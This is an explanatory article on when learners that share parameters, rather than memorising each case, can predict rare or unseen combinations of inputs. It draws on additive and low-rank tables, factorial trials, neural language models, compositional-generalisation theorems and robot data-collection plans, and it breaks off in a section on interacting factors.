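# Parameter sharing versus memorisation: when a learner can generalise to rare or unseen combinations of inputs

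## What is the difference between sharing parameters and memorising each case?

In machine learning, a program called a learner fits a model to examples and uses it to predict new cases. Each case usually combines the values of several variables, such as the colour, shape and size of an object, the treatments a patient receives, or the successive words of a sentence. The number of possible cases is the product of the number of values each variable can take, and as variables are added it soon exceeds the size of any data set anyone could collect. The learner therefore has to predict many cases for which it has little or no data.

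A learner that memorises stores a separate answer for every case, so data on one case don't affect its answer for any other. A learner that shares parameters learns quantities that many cases have in common and reuses them for cases with little data. Most real systems do some of both.

A *factor* is one of the variables that describe an input, such as colour. A *combination* is one value for every factor, such as small, red and star-shaped, and corresponds to one cell in the table of all possible inputs. A *parameter* is a number that the learner adjusts to fit its examples.

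### The lookup table and the additive model

Suppose a workshop wants to predict how many minutes a wooden toy will take to finish. Toys come in ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, which makes 1,000 combinations. A *lookup table* has one parameter for each combination. Its prediction for a small red star is the average time of past small red stars, and the times of large red stars or small blue ones don't affect it.

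An *additive model* has a different form:

y = base + a(i) + b(j) + c(k)

Here i, j and k stand for the toy's colour, shape and size. Say the average toy takes 40 minutes, red toys take 3 minutes more than average, stars take 8 more and small toys take 5 fewer. The prediction for a small red star is then 40 + 3 + 8 − 5 = 46 minutes. The model adds the same 3 minutes to its prediction for all 100 combinations that contain red, so this is called a *shared effect*. Each factor's ten effects are differences from an average, so they sum to zero and any nine of them determine the tenth. The model therefore has 1 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 28 free parameters, compared with the table's 1,000.

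Suppose the workshop has 2,000 past timings, two for each combination, and each timing includes random noise with standard deviation s. The table averages two timings per cell, so its prediction has a standard error of s/√2, or about 0.71s. For a small red star, the additive model adds the averages of 200 timings of red toys, 200 of stars and 200 of small toys, then subtracts twice the overall average. The variance of the result is s² × 28/2,000, where 28 is the number of parameters and 2,000 is the number of examples, so the standard error is about 0.12s. The table would need roughly 71 timings of every combination, or some 71,000 in all, to match it.

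The two models differ more when a cell is empty. If both timings of the small red star are deleted, the table cannot estimate that toy's time, because its parameter for that cell could take any value without changing the fit to the remaining data. The additive model still gives an estimate, and its standard error rises from 0.118s to 0.120s. Balanced data also make the table look better than it otherwise would. If the 2,000 timings had fallen on the combinations at random, about 135 cells would be empty and about 270 would have only one timing.

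Medical statisticians face this choice when they test two treatments in one trial, giving some patients A, some B, some both and some neither. *Estimands for factorial trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to analyse the results. Analysis "at the margins" compares everyone who received A with everyone who did not, so every patient's data helps to estimate the effect of A. Analysis "inside the table" treats the four groups as separate arms. The first is more efficient and can be extended to more treatments. For example, the protocol *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder* combines four components of a therapy into sixteen conditions, and estimates the effect of each component from all the participants by comparing eight conditions with the other eight.

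Sharing parameters introduces bias wherever the shared form is wrong. Kahan and colleagues stress that the analysis at the margins is sound only if A has the same effect with and without B. In an invented trial in their paper, 50% of untreated patients have the event, compared with 33.3% of those on A alone and 9.1% of those on B alone. Subtracting both reductions from 50% predicts a rate of −7.6% for patients on both treatments, which is impossible. The actual rate in the example is 4.8%. A model that adds percentages shares the wrong quantity here, because each treatment multiplies the odds of the event by a constant.

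The more data there is, the less bias is worth accepting. Suppose small red stars really take d minutes longer than the best additive formula gives (statisticians call this leftover an *interaction*). Extra timings keep shrinking the table's error, but they never remove d from the additive model's error. With two timings per combination, the additive model has the smaller expected squared error for that toy if d is below about 0.70s. With fifty, the threshold falls to about 0.14s. Purdue University's *Which Two-Way Model to Use?*, a set of statistics notes, recommends the additive model only where earlier experiments or some other argument justify it, and the full table otherwise. That advice is hard to follow when there is little data. With one observation per cell, the full table fits every observation exactly, which leaves no way to estimate the noise.

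### Rare combinations, unseen combinations and unseen values

"The model has not seen this before" can describe quite different situations. A *rare combination* appears in training only a few times, so the lookup table's estimate for it is noisy, and shared effects can make that estimate more stable. An *unseen combination* never appears in training, although each of its values appears there in other combinations, like the small red star after the deletion. The table has no estimate for an unseen combination, so the learner can only use shared effects to predict it.

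The third situation is a factor value that never appeared. If the workshop takes its first order for a turquoise toy, the additive model has no data for estimating a(turquoise), and neither model has an estimate for any of the 100 turquoise combinations. The learner needs another connection between turquoise and the colours it has data on, such as a measurement of the pigment or an assumption in the model's design that all colours behave alike.

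### Sharing by design and sharing that a learner finds

People use "parameter sharing" in two senses. In the narrower sense, the designer of a network ties weights together before training, so that the same number is used in many places. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, and a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence.

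In *Metaphors We Learn By*, Memisevic (2022) roughly estimates how many weights convolution saves. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. Connecting every input to every unit in a first layer of the same size takes about 23 billion weights. Restricting each unit to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels leaves 300 weights per unit, or about 45 million in total (Memisevic prints 4.5 million, which is too low by a factor of ten). Using the same set of 300 patch detectors at every position reduces the total to 90,000.

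A network with shared weights can generalise even to a value that an input never took in training, if the sharing matches the task. In 1998 the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a test in which a network learns to copy five-digit binary numbers. The training numbers are all even, so their last digit is always 0, and the test numbers are all odd. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran the test on two single-layer networks that differed only in whether the digit positions shared weights. Both reached 100% on the sixteen training numbers. Over 100 runs, the network without sharing copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, while the convolutional network, which shared weights, copied all of them.

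Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the activity of its input. The last input was 0 throughout training, so in the unshared network its outgoing weights kept their random starting values, and a 1 in that position later fed random numbers into the output. The convolutional network used the same weights at the other four positions, where 1s were common, so those weights were trained. It succeeded in large part because Mitchell and Bowers knew that copying works the same way at every position and designed the network accordingly.

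The additive model belongs with these designs because whoever writes its formula decides in advance that red has the same effect everywhere. In the second sense of sharing, a learner comes to reuse an effect without being designed to. For example, the design of a general-purpose network with separate inputs for red, star and small doesn't specify what its internal units should respond to. Training may produce a unit that responds to red in any shape, and then every red example helps to set its weights. It may also produce a unit that responds only to small red stars. This is *memorisation*, which means fitting a training case through parameters that serve that case alone. Both kinds of unit can help to fit the training data.

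Memisevic points out that stacking layers already makes reuse possible, because all the units in a later layer draw on the same earlier units and therefore on the same weights. He also counts transfer learning as sharing, in which engineers train a network on a large collection of images, keep most of its layers, and retrain only the last part on a new task with few examples. But an architecture that permits reuse does not guarantee it, so one has to test the trained network to see whether it has learned to reuse its weights. Tied weights don't require this test because the sharing is specified in the network's design.

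### From counting word sequences to sharing word vectors

Over the past quarter-century, language modelling, the task of predicting the next word of a text, moved from memorising each case to sharing parameters. The older *n-gram* models count how often sequences of words occur in the training text. A bigram model (n = 2) estimates the probability of "slippers" after "ruby" by dividing the number of times "ruby slippers" occurs by the number of times "ruby" does. The two word positions are the factors, and the pair of words is the combination.

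Almost all the cells of such a table are empty. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example of Shakespeare, whose works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 844 million pairs, so the text can fill little more than one cell in a thousand. A table of four-word sequences has about 7 × 10¹⁷ cells, and a four-word model trained on the plays reproduces whole phrases from them, such as a line from *King John*. The textbook gives "ruby slippers" as an example of an unseen combination. Both words may occur in a training text that lacks the phrase, and raw counts then give the phrase a probability of zero.

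In practice, nobody used the bare table of counts. The crudest fix adds one to every count. Jurafsky and Martin show that in a small collection of restaurant queries, this cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, because so much of the probability goes to word pairs that never occurred. It also gives the same probability to all words that never followed a given word, however absurd the pair. Better methods fall back on shorter contexts, so the estimate for a rare three-word sequence draws on the counts for its last two words. This is a limited kind of sharing, between contexts that end in the same words, so the counts for "cat" still don't inform the estimates for "dog".

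In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) replaced the table with a network. The network looks up a vector for each preceding word, a list of 30 to 100 numbers in their experiments. It joins these vectors end to end, passes them through a layer of hidden units, and computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the word vectors and the network's weights together to raise the probability of the words that actually came next.

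The output changes smoothly with the vectors, so words with nearby vectors lead to similar predictions. If "cat" is close to "dog" and "walking" is close to "running", a single training sentence about a cat walking in the bedroom also raises the probability of a sentence about a dog running in a room, and of sentences that swap only some of these words.

A model that shares parameters can need far fewer of them than a table that stores every case separately. For news text, Bengio and colleagues used a vocabulary of 17,964 words and trained a neural network to predict each word from the previous five. A table with a cell for every possible six-word sequence would need about 3 × 10²⁵ cells. By their formula, the network had about 12 million parameters, and this number grows only linearly with vocabulary size and context length.

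They scored the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word, so lower is better. On the Brown corpus, with 800,000 words of English for training, the best network reached 252 and the best n-gram model 312. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the figures were 109 and 117. The smaller gain on the larger corpus fits the idea that sharing matters most when data are scarce. It is weak evidence, though, because the team had computing time for only five passes over the news text. Both network scores also came from blending the network's probabilities with those of a three-word counting model. On the Brown corpus, the blend beat the network alone in every configuration they tried, so the stored counts were still useful alongside the shared vectors.

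This model shares parameters in both senses. By design, "cat" has the same vector in every position, because, as *Neural Networks*, a chapter in the 2024 draft of the same textbook, explains, any word will sooner or later appear in every position. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" may also become close during training because the two words occur in similar contexts, though the design doesn't require this.

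A word that never occurred in training has no vector. For a variant of their model, Bengio and colleagues proposed giving the new word a temporary vector, the average of the vectors of the words the network predicted in its place, weighted by their probabilities. Current systems mostly avoid the problem by splitting text into fragments, down to single letters if necessary, so that a new word becomes an unseen combination of familiar pieces.

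### Two meanings of "interpolation"

Predicting an unseen combination from seen values can be called interpolation, but the word already has two technical meanings, which can cause confusion.

In one sense, used by Belkin (2021) in *Fit without fear*, interpolation means fitting the data exactly, including the noise. Recent theory, such as *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025), uses "interpolators" for models that do this. A lookup table with one example per cell fits its data exactly, but so does a large network that has learned shared effects and then fitted the remaining noise. An exact fit alone therefore doesn't show whether a learner has memorised. From here on, "fits the training data exactly" stands for this meaning.

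In the other meaning, a model interpolates when a new point falls within the convex hull of the training points, that is, when it is a weighted average of them with no negative weights. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and argue that interpolation almost never happens in high dimensions. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, the training set has to grow roughly as 2^(d/2)/d to keep new points inside the hull, or to about 11 trillion examples at d = 100. They conclude that all current models extrapolate, so the distinction is a poor guide to performance. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that most test points do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. He too found the hull a poor criterion,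 because measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better.

For combinations of discrete values, the hull doesn't show which unseen cases a model can predict. If each toy is written as a string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each value it has, every combination is a corner of a high-dimensional cube. No corner is a weighted average of other corners, so every unseen combination counts as extrapolation, including the small red star that the additive model predicts to within 0.12s. The additive model can predict it because its corner equals small red circle plus small blue star minus small blue circle. The minus sign puts the corner outside the hull but doesn't affect the prediction.

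*Interpolation* will therefore mean, from here on, predicting an unseen combination whose values all appeared in training. A turquoise toy falls outside it.

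## Which structures let a learner predict a combination it has never seen?

A learner can predict an unseen combination only if the process that generates the data relates that combination's cell in the table to other cells, and if the *training support*, the set of combinations that appear in training, includes enough of those other cells. For the additive model, a short proof shows when both conditions hold. Multiplicative and low-rank tables follow similar rules. Theorems also exist for processes built from several stages, but they rest on assumptions that practitioners often cannot check.

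### How an additive table fills in a missing cell

Take toys of a single size, so that the workshop's table has a row for each colour and a column for each shape. Leave noise aside and write y(i,j) for the finishing time of colour i and shape j. In the additive model y(i,j) = a(i) + b(j), with the base time folded into the row effects. Now pick a second colour k and a second shape l, and suppose the workshop has timed three cells: (i,l), (k,j) and (k,l). Then

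y(i,l) + y(k,j) − y(k,l) = [a(i) + b(l)] + [a(k) + b(j)] − [a(k) + b(l)] = a(i) + b(j) = y(i,j)

The effects of k and l cancel, which leaves the value of the missing cell. If red circles take 35 minutes, blue circles 32 and blue stars 40, then red stars must take 43, because red takes 3 minutes longer than blue for stars, just as it does for circles.

The rule never uses a(i) or b(j) separately, and they could not be determined from any amount of data, because adding 5 to every row effect a(i) and subtracting 5 from every column effect b(j) leaves the table unchanged. An additive table with n1 rows and n2 columns therefore has n1 + n2 − 1 free numbers. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that is 1,999 free numbers, compared with a million for a lookup table.

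### Which cells someone has to observe

The rule needs three corners of a rectangle, which the data often don't contain, but applying it repeatedly can still fill in the missing cell. Whether this works depends on a graph with a point for every row and every column, and a link between a row and a column whenever training contains their cell. The data determine cell (i,j) exactly when a path of links joins row i to column j. They therefore determine the whole table exactly when the graph is connected, meaning that a path joins every pair of points.

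If such a path exists, alternately adding and subtracting the observed values along it, starting with a plus, gives a(i) + b(j). Each row or column between the two ends enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so its effect cancels. A path from a row to a column has an odd number of links, so the last value also has a plus sign, which leaves a(i) and b(j) both positive in the sum. The rectangle rule is the case with three links.

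If no path connects row i to column j, the data fit equally well with any value in cell (i,j). We can add a constant c to the effects of all rows in the group reachable from row i, including row i itself, and subtract c from the effects of all columns in that group. Each observed cell has its row and column either both in the group or both outside it, so the predictions for observed cells stay the same. Column j is outside the group, so the prediction for (i,j) changes by c, which can be any number.

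In the first design for a 4 by 4 table, the workshop measures the times for one full row and one full column, which form an L of seven cells.

| | Star | Circle | Square | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 34 | 36 | 39 |
| Blue | 33 | ? | ? | ? |
| Green | 35 | ? | ? | ? |
| Yellow | 38 | ? | ? | ? |

Every missing cell forms a rectangle with three cells from the red row and the star column, so its time can be calculated from theirs. A green heart, for instance, takes 35 + 39 − 30 = 44 minutes. In the second design, the workshop times eight cells in two blocks.

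| | Star | Circle | Square | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 34 | ? | ? |
| Blue | 33 | 37 | ? | ? |
| Green | ? | ? | 41 | 44 |
| Yellow | ? | ? | 44 | 47 |

These data determine none of the missing cells. A green star may take 35 minutes, as it does in the first table. But if the effects of green and yellow are 10 minutes higher and those of square and heart 10 minutes lower, all eight timings stay the same, while the green star takes 45 minutes and the red square takes 26 instead of 36. No colour in one block was timed with a shape from the other, so the data don't fix the offset between the blocks. The eight timings supply only six independent facts about seven free numbers, because the fourth cell of each block follows from its other three. Timing a green star would fix the offset and so determine all the missing cells.

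A connected graph on eight points needs at least seven links, so a design needs at least seven cells to determine every combination of the four colours and four shapes. The four cells on the diagonal (red star, blue circle, green square, yellow heart) show every colour and every shape once, but they form four unconnected pairs, so they don't determine any other combination.

Three or more factors require a calculation with the strings of 0s and 1s described earlier, because the drawing is no longer enough. The training data determine the prediction for an unseen combination exactly when its string is a weighted sum of training strings, where the weights can be negative. With N factors of k values each, predicting every unseen combination requires at least 1 + N(k − 1) training combinations. For the 1,000 kinds of toy, the minimum is 28, one for each free parameter.

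Economists run this check routinely. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) treats test scores as the sum of a student effect and a teacher effect, and links two teachers when at least one student has had both. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (He and Robin, 2026) treats wages as the sum of a worker effect and a firm effect. Workers who change jobs link the firms, and a standard algorithm finds the connected groups. Analysts then usually keep the largest group and drop the rest. *Estimating Counterfactual Matrix Means with Short Panel Data* (2023) traces the same assumption through several methods for inferring unobserved outcomes.

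With noisy data, the arrangement of the links also matters. If each cell has one timing with noise variance s², a prediction that adds and subtracts m timings has variance m × s². In the L, the colour and shape of every missing cell are three links apart. A staircase through the table (red star, blue star, blue circle, green circle, green square, yellow square, yellow heart) also connects every colour and shape with seven cells, but red and heart are seven links apart. The average variance over the nine missing cells is about 4.1s² for the staircase, compared with 3s² for the L.

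Real data can have far worse bottlenecks, where only a few job changes connect two large groups of firms. He and Robin found that in French wage records ordinary least squares, even within the largest connected group, implied that high-paying firms tended to employ workers whose own effects on wages were low. Ridge regression, which pulls all effects towards zero and so introduces some bias, reversed the sign of this correlation. It always returns an answer, even for a disconnected table, but then the penalty alone, not the data, determines the offset between the disconnected parts.

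### Multiplicative and low-rank tables

In a multiplicative table y(i,j) = u(i) × v(j), so ratios transfer where the additive table transfers differences. Taking logarithms of positive values gives an additive table, so there are again n1 + n2 − 1 free numbers, and the rectangle rule becomes

y(i,j) = y(i,l) × y(k,j) / y(k,l)

The invented drug trial described earlier follows this rule when its risks are written as odds. Patients had odds of 1 without treatment, 0.5 on drug A and 0.1 on drug B, so the rule gives odds of 0.05 for both drugs together. That is a risk of 4.8%, which matches the actual rate. *Obtaining error-minimizing estimates and universal entry-wise error bounds for low-rank matrix completion* (2013) shows that one can reconstruct the whole table if and only if the graph is connected. The rule divides by an observed value, so reconstruction can fail if that value is zero.

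Additive and multiplicative tables are both special cases of *low-rank* tables, in which

y(i,j) = u1(i) × v1(j) + u2(i) × v2(j) + … + ur(i) × vr(j)

The number of terms r is the rank. Film ratings are the usual example, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Each term might represent one aspect of taste. For violence, the term would be how much the viewer likes violence multiplied by how violent the film is. A multiplicative table has rank one, and an additive table has rank at most two, since a(i) + b(j) = a(i) × 1 + 1 × b(j).

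The formula contains r(n1 + n2) numbers, but many choices of them give the same table, because we can mix the r aspects of taste with each other and undo the mixing on the film side. This removes r² degrees of freedom, leaving r(n1 + n2 − r). A 1,000 by 1,000 table of rank 5 has 5 × 1,995 = 9,975 degrees of freedom, about 1% of its million cells.

In a table of rank r, any row is a weighted sum of r other rows, provided that those r rows are independent, and this makes it possible to fill in missing cells. Suppose the rank is two. Ben rated two films 4 and 2, Carla rated them 2 and 4, and Anna gave both a 3. Anna's row is then half Ben's plus half Carla's, so if Ben gives a third film 5 and Carla gives it 1, Anna's rating must be 3. In general, the learner finds the weights from r columns where all these rows have known values, then applies them to the column with the gap. An L of known cells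 therefore still works if it is thick enough. In the large table, five complete rows and five complete columns hold 5,000 + 5,000 − 25 = 9,975 cells, exactly the number of free numbers. A small table needs a much larger share of its cells. A 4 by 4 table of rank two has 12 free numbers, so at least 12 of its 16 cells must be in the data.

Connectedness is not sufficient above rank one. At rank two, for example, a single rating cannot determine a viewer's two weights. Even when the observed cells don't fix a missing value, they may narrow it to a few possibilities. Singer and Cucuringu (2009), in *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory*, give a symmetric 3 by 3 table of rank two in which the one missing value may be either 3 or 3.4. The paper also provides a randomised test of whether a pattern of observed cells allows only one completion. Király, Theran and Tomioka (2012),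 in *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, showed that for almost every table, whether a missing cell has only one possible value depends only on the rank and on the positions of the observed cells. An analyst who assumes a rank can therefore check a data-collection plan before collecting any data.

The best-known results replace this check with an assumption about how the data arose. In *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, Candès and Recht (2008) assumed that the observed cells of an n by n table are a uniformly random sample. They also assumed incoherence, which means that the table's content is not concentrated in a few rows or columns. This rules out cases such as a table of zeros with a single 1 in the corner. That table has rank one, but someone who sees a random 90% of its cells will miss the 1 a tenth of the time and conclude that every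 cell is zero. Under both assumptions, if the rank r is not too large, about C × n^1.2 × r × log n observed cells are enough to recover the table exactly with very high probability, where C is a constant.

Their method selects the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that match the observed cells. The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values (the sizes of its independent components). Minimising it is a workable substitute for minimising the rank itself, because the known exact methods for minimising rank take too long to be practical.

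No method can succeed with fewer than 2nr − r² cells, which is 9,975 for the large table, while the original formula with C = 1 requires about 137,500. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) showed that minimising the nuclear norm succeeds with about nr cells times a power of log n. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (2009) brought the requirement to within a small constant and one logarithmic factor of the minimum.

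A practitioner can rarely confirm these assumptions. Incoherence is a property of the complete table, which nobody has, and viewers don't choose films at random. Singer and Cucuringu designed their test for such non-random gaps. The low-rank assumption is easier to test by hiding some observed cells and measuring how well the method recovers them, but this only tests cells like the ones that were observed.

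### Outputs built by a known rule

In tables a factor value contributes one or a few numbers. In an image it may contribute thousands of pixels, and nearer objects hide farther ones. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, describe such data by

f(z1, …, zK) = C(φ1(z1), …, φK(zK))

Each z describes one component, φ turns that description into an intermediate output, such as a picture of one object, and the composition function C combines these outputs. What the learner learns about φ1 transfers to every setting of the other components.

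Their theorem puts two conditions on the training data. *Compositional support* means that every component value in the test also occurs somewhere in training. *Sufficient support* means that for each value of a component, the training cases containing it together reveal all of that component's output. Formally, the derivatives of C with respect to the component's output, summed over a finite set of such cases, must form a matrix of full rank. For two overlapping objects, every pixel of the rear one must be visible in at least one training image.

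Compositional support alone is not enough, since both the diagonal and the two-block design in the 4 by 4 table satisfy it and fail. The theorem avoids this problem because its proof concerns quantities that vary continuously. The proof recovers the slope of each φ at every point, then adds up the slopes from one starting point where model and truth agree. A thin band along the diagonal can therefore be enough, much as the staircase was. Separate values such as star and circle have no slope between them, so generalisation again depends on which cells connect.

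Wiedemer and colleagues tested this by training networks to draw images of two small shapes from descriptions of each shape's position, size, colour and form. In the training images, one shape stayed near a base setting while the other varied freely, so the combinations again formed an L. One network had a separate drawing module for each shape and a built-in rule for laying one picture over the other. The other had roughly as many parameters but no such division. Success was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. When trained on random combinations, the undivided network scored 0.93 and the divided one 0.96. When trained on the L, the undivided network scored −0.50 over all combinations and the divided one 0.95.

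The divided network also generalised from a broad diagonal band, scoring 0.95, but its score fell to 0.59 when the band was so narrow that the front shape always hid parts of the rear one. A version that let each module output its own transparency did better still, even though no training set can satisfy the sufficient support condition for it. The conditions are therefore sufficient for generalisation but not necessary.

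The strongest assumption is that the model has the true composition function. A graphics programmer may know this function and, given labels for every component, can then check the support conditions. But Wiedemer and colleagues note that the function is unknown for language. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), whose main theorem has a machine-checked proof, suggests that some such knowledge is necessary. Under a few assumptions, guaranteed generalisation requires, among other things, that the model's order of computation match the way the task is put together.

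### Tasks made from hidden modules

Sometimes the learner sees neither the composition rule's ingredients nor which of them it is looking at. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, studied tasks in which a "teacher" network produces the answers. Its first-layer weights are a weighted sum of a few modules,

W = z1 × Θ1 + z2 × Θ2 + … + zM × ΘM

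where each Θ is a full set of weights and most of the z's are zero in any one task. A "student" network of the same design sees inputs and answers but not the z's. It stores M modules, while the number of possible selections grows exponentially with M.

Training on every module is again not enough. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student can fit all of these perfectly and still fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. A network's hidden units can swap places without changing its output, so the student may store modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another. Combining modules 1 and 6 then adds weights that belong to different units. As with the free offset in the two-block table, the solution is to link the two groups, here by adding tasks that combine 3 with 4. Schug and colleagues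 call this *connected support*. They prove that, with connected support, a student that perfectly fits a number of tasks proportional to the number of modules will generalise to every combination, so five of the fifteen possible pairs are enough in this example.

The proof requires a student no larger than the teacher. A student with as many modules as training tasks could memorise each task in its own module, like a lookup table. In experiments, a slightly oversized student learned best, but with discrete tasks, recovery of the modules got worse once the student had more than about eight times the teacher's hidden units or twice its modules. Links between training combinations also mattered outside the theorem's exact setting. A grid-world agent made less accurate predictions for new mixtures of preferences when its training combined preferences only within separate clusters than when the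 clusters were linked, even though it saw a comparable number of combinations.

An engineer can check connectedness in minutes if they built the tasks from a list of skills, but not if they only suspect that the tasks share hidden modules. The theorem also assumes unlimited data for each task and a network that fits the data perfectly, which ordinary training isn't guaranteed to achieve.

### Processes with several levels

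In the structures described so far, a single step combines all the components into the output. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows many steps. A description such as "peacock eating rice" sets high-level variables, which set lower-level ones such as a beak, a tail and the contact between beak and food, and the lowest level produces the image. Each variable depends on the variables directly above it through a function that can take any form.

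A learner can provably predict a new combination if, for each hidden variable, some training combination allowed all the values that the variable's parents can take under the new one. Different variables can rely on different training combinations. For example, the learner can get the function for beak and rice from pictures of chickens eating rice, and the function for the tail from pictures of peacocks.

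This kind of coverage requirement applies to each function separately, so it grows with the number of parents each function has, not with the total number of factors. Suppose toys come in ten sizes, ten shapes and ten colours, and finishing one consists of sanding, whose time depends arbitrarily on size and shape, and painting, whose time depends arbitrarily on size and colour. Each stage then has a table of 100 cells. If the workshop logs the stages separately, it can fill both tables with 100 toys by pairing each shape with a different colour within each size. The two tables then determine the finishing times of the other 900 toys.

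If the workshop logs only the total time and not the time for each stage, 100 toys are no longer enough. At any given size, the total times form an additive table of shapes and colours, which needs 19 linked cells, so the ten sizes need 190 toys.

Kong and colleagues therefore add a second theorem, on recovering the hidden variables from text-image pairs. It assumes that the image preserves all the information in the hidden variables, that variables on the same level don't directly influence each other, and that lower-level variables respond to higher ones in sufficiently varied ways. They concede that checking the hidden graph on real data is difficult.

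Their test is indirect. They modified the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to receive finer descriptions in its later steps and to keep the image regions for different concepts apart. Its score on a benchmark of complex prompts rose from 63.2 to 79.3, but the new version also had a different text encoder and more training data. Removing the penalty that kept concepts apart, which stood in for the theory's sparse graph, raised two of the benchmark's sub-scores and lowered others. The higher overall score shows that the image generator improved, but it is weak evidence that images have the structure the theorem requires.

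### Choosing which demonstrations to give a robot

A robot that learns by imitation needs human demonstrations, and someone has to spend time changing factors such as the object, table height or camera between them. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares plans for collecting these demonstrations. It measures effort by the number of factor changes, so replacing both the object and the table counts as two. The L plan varies one factor at a time from a base setting. The stair plan also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes, and the diagonal plan changes every factor at once to values not yet used.

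The simulations first varied two factors with ten values each. Covering all 100 combinations took 100 factor changes. The L, stair and diagonal plans used only 20, yet they often came close to the success rate of full coverage and generally beat random sampling with the same number of changes. When five factors varied together, only the stair plan clearly beat random sampling.

These results don't follow the additive theory closely. By that theory, the diagonal determines nothing, and the L should be slightly more reliable than the stair. The theory probably fits poorly because a robot's controller, called a policy, is not an additive table. Several of the simulated factors, such as table texture and distracting objects, should not affect the movement, so a policy that learns to ignore them has no offset to estimate. The stair plan also shows changed values together, while the L shows each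 one only with the other factors at their base values.

The real robot had to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. Five factors with four values each gave 1,024 combinations, and the L and stair plans each covered 16, the additive minimum of 1 + 5 × 3. Gao and colleagues trained a policy on the L plan and tested it on 90 unseen settings that changed two factors from the base. It succeeded in 59 when training also included BridgeData V2, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and in 28 when it didn't. A policy trained on BridgeData V2 and demonstrations from only the base setting succeeded in 22.

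Success varied with the pair of factors. Fork type and table texture combined successfully in 8 of 9 settings, but fork position and table height did so in only 2 of 9, probably because both alter the grasp. In two other kitchens, which also contained values absent from training, the stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, the L policy in 24 and the policy trained without variation in 1.

The latest successor, *Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, July 2026), adds to the stair. Qi, Ye and colleagues first measured which parts of an instruction robot policies tend to neglect. Most of the six policies they tested followed colour most readily, and verbs and sizes least. Their "V" plan collects data for a staircase, made up of the diagonal and the cells just below it, and for one full column chosen to help with the neglected factor. In additive terms, the column is a shortcut that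 brings every cell of the table within three links.

The plans were compared on a real robot arm in three tasks. Each task was a 4 by 4 grid of instructions, such as taking a bun of a given colour from a given place. Over four comparisons, each with 48 trials per plan, the V plan succeeded in 119 of 192 trials, random sampling in 88 and the L plan in 64. With only 100 demonstrations for the bun task, the V plan also beat full coverage, which spread those demonstrations over all sixteen instructions, about six for each.

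The L came last, which reverses the order that Gao and colleagues found in simulation, so no ranking of these plans holds for every robot and task. Qi and colleagues didn't test the plain stair, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the extra column.

Another option is to choose the next cells based on where the robot fails. In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with the diagonal of a grid, such as object texture against object shape, test the policy on the whole grid, and add demonstrations where it does badly. They report success rates more than 45% higher with a fifth to a tenth of the demonstrations. When planning the next round, their procedure treats two opposite corners of a rectangle as covering the other two. In an additive table, two opposite corners determine only the sum of the other two, so the procedure relies on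 repeated testing to find cells where this assumption is wrong.

A learner may fail to predict an unseen combination even when it has seen each part in training. Suppose a lamp stands to the left or right of an object and points left or right. In training, the lamp is either on the right pointing left or on the left pointing right, and it lights the object both times. In the two unseen combinations, the lamp points away and the object is dark, which neither the lamp's position nor its direction predicts on its own.

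## What happens when the factors interact?

In the lamp example, a lit object has the value 1 and a dark one has the value 0. Suppose training also includes one of the dark cases, the lamp on the left pointing left. The rectangle rule then predicts 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for the lamp on the right pointing right, but the object is dark, so the correct value is 0. The rule assumes that moving the lamp has the same effect whichever way it points, but turning the lamp round reverses that effect.

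### The error on the missing cell

The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. In the workshop, a plain toy takes 50 minutes, a varnished one 60 and one with a stencilled pattern 65. Nobody has timed a toy with both varnish and a pattern.

| | No pattern | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No varnish | 50 | 65 |
| Varnish | 60 | ? |

The additive model predicts 60 + 65 − 50 = 75 minutes. But suppose the workshop sends toys that need both to a machine that does the whole job in 40. The prediction is then wrong by 35 minutes, which is exactly the size of the interaction:

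interaction = y(both) − y(varnish) − y(pattern) + y(neither) = 40 − 60 − 65 + 50 = −35

Moving terms around gives y(both) = 75 + interaction, so the additive model always misses the fourth cell by the interaction, whatever its size.

The other three cells can't show whether the factors interact. The additive model has three free parameters (a base time, an effect of varnish and an effect of the pattern), so it fits any three timings perfectly. It would fit them equally well whether the toy with both took 40 minutes, 75 or 300. Timing more toys of the three known kinds doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 75 minutes more precise.

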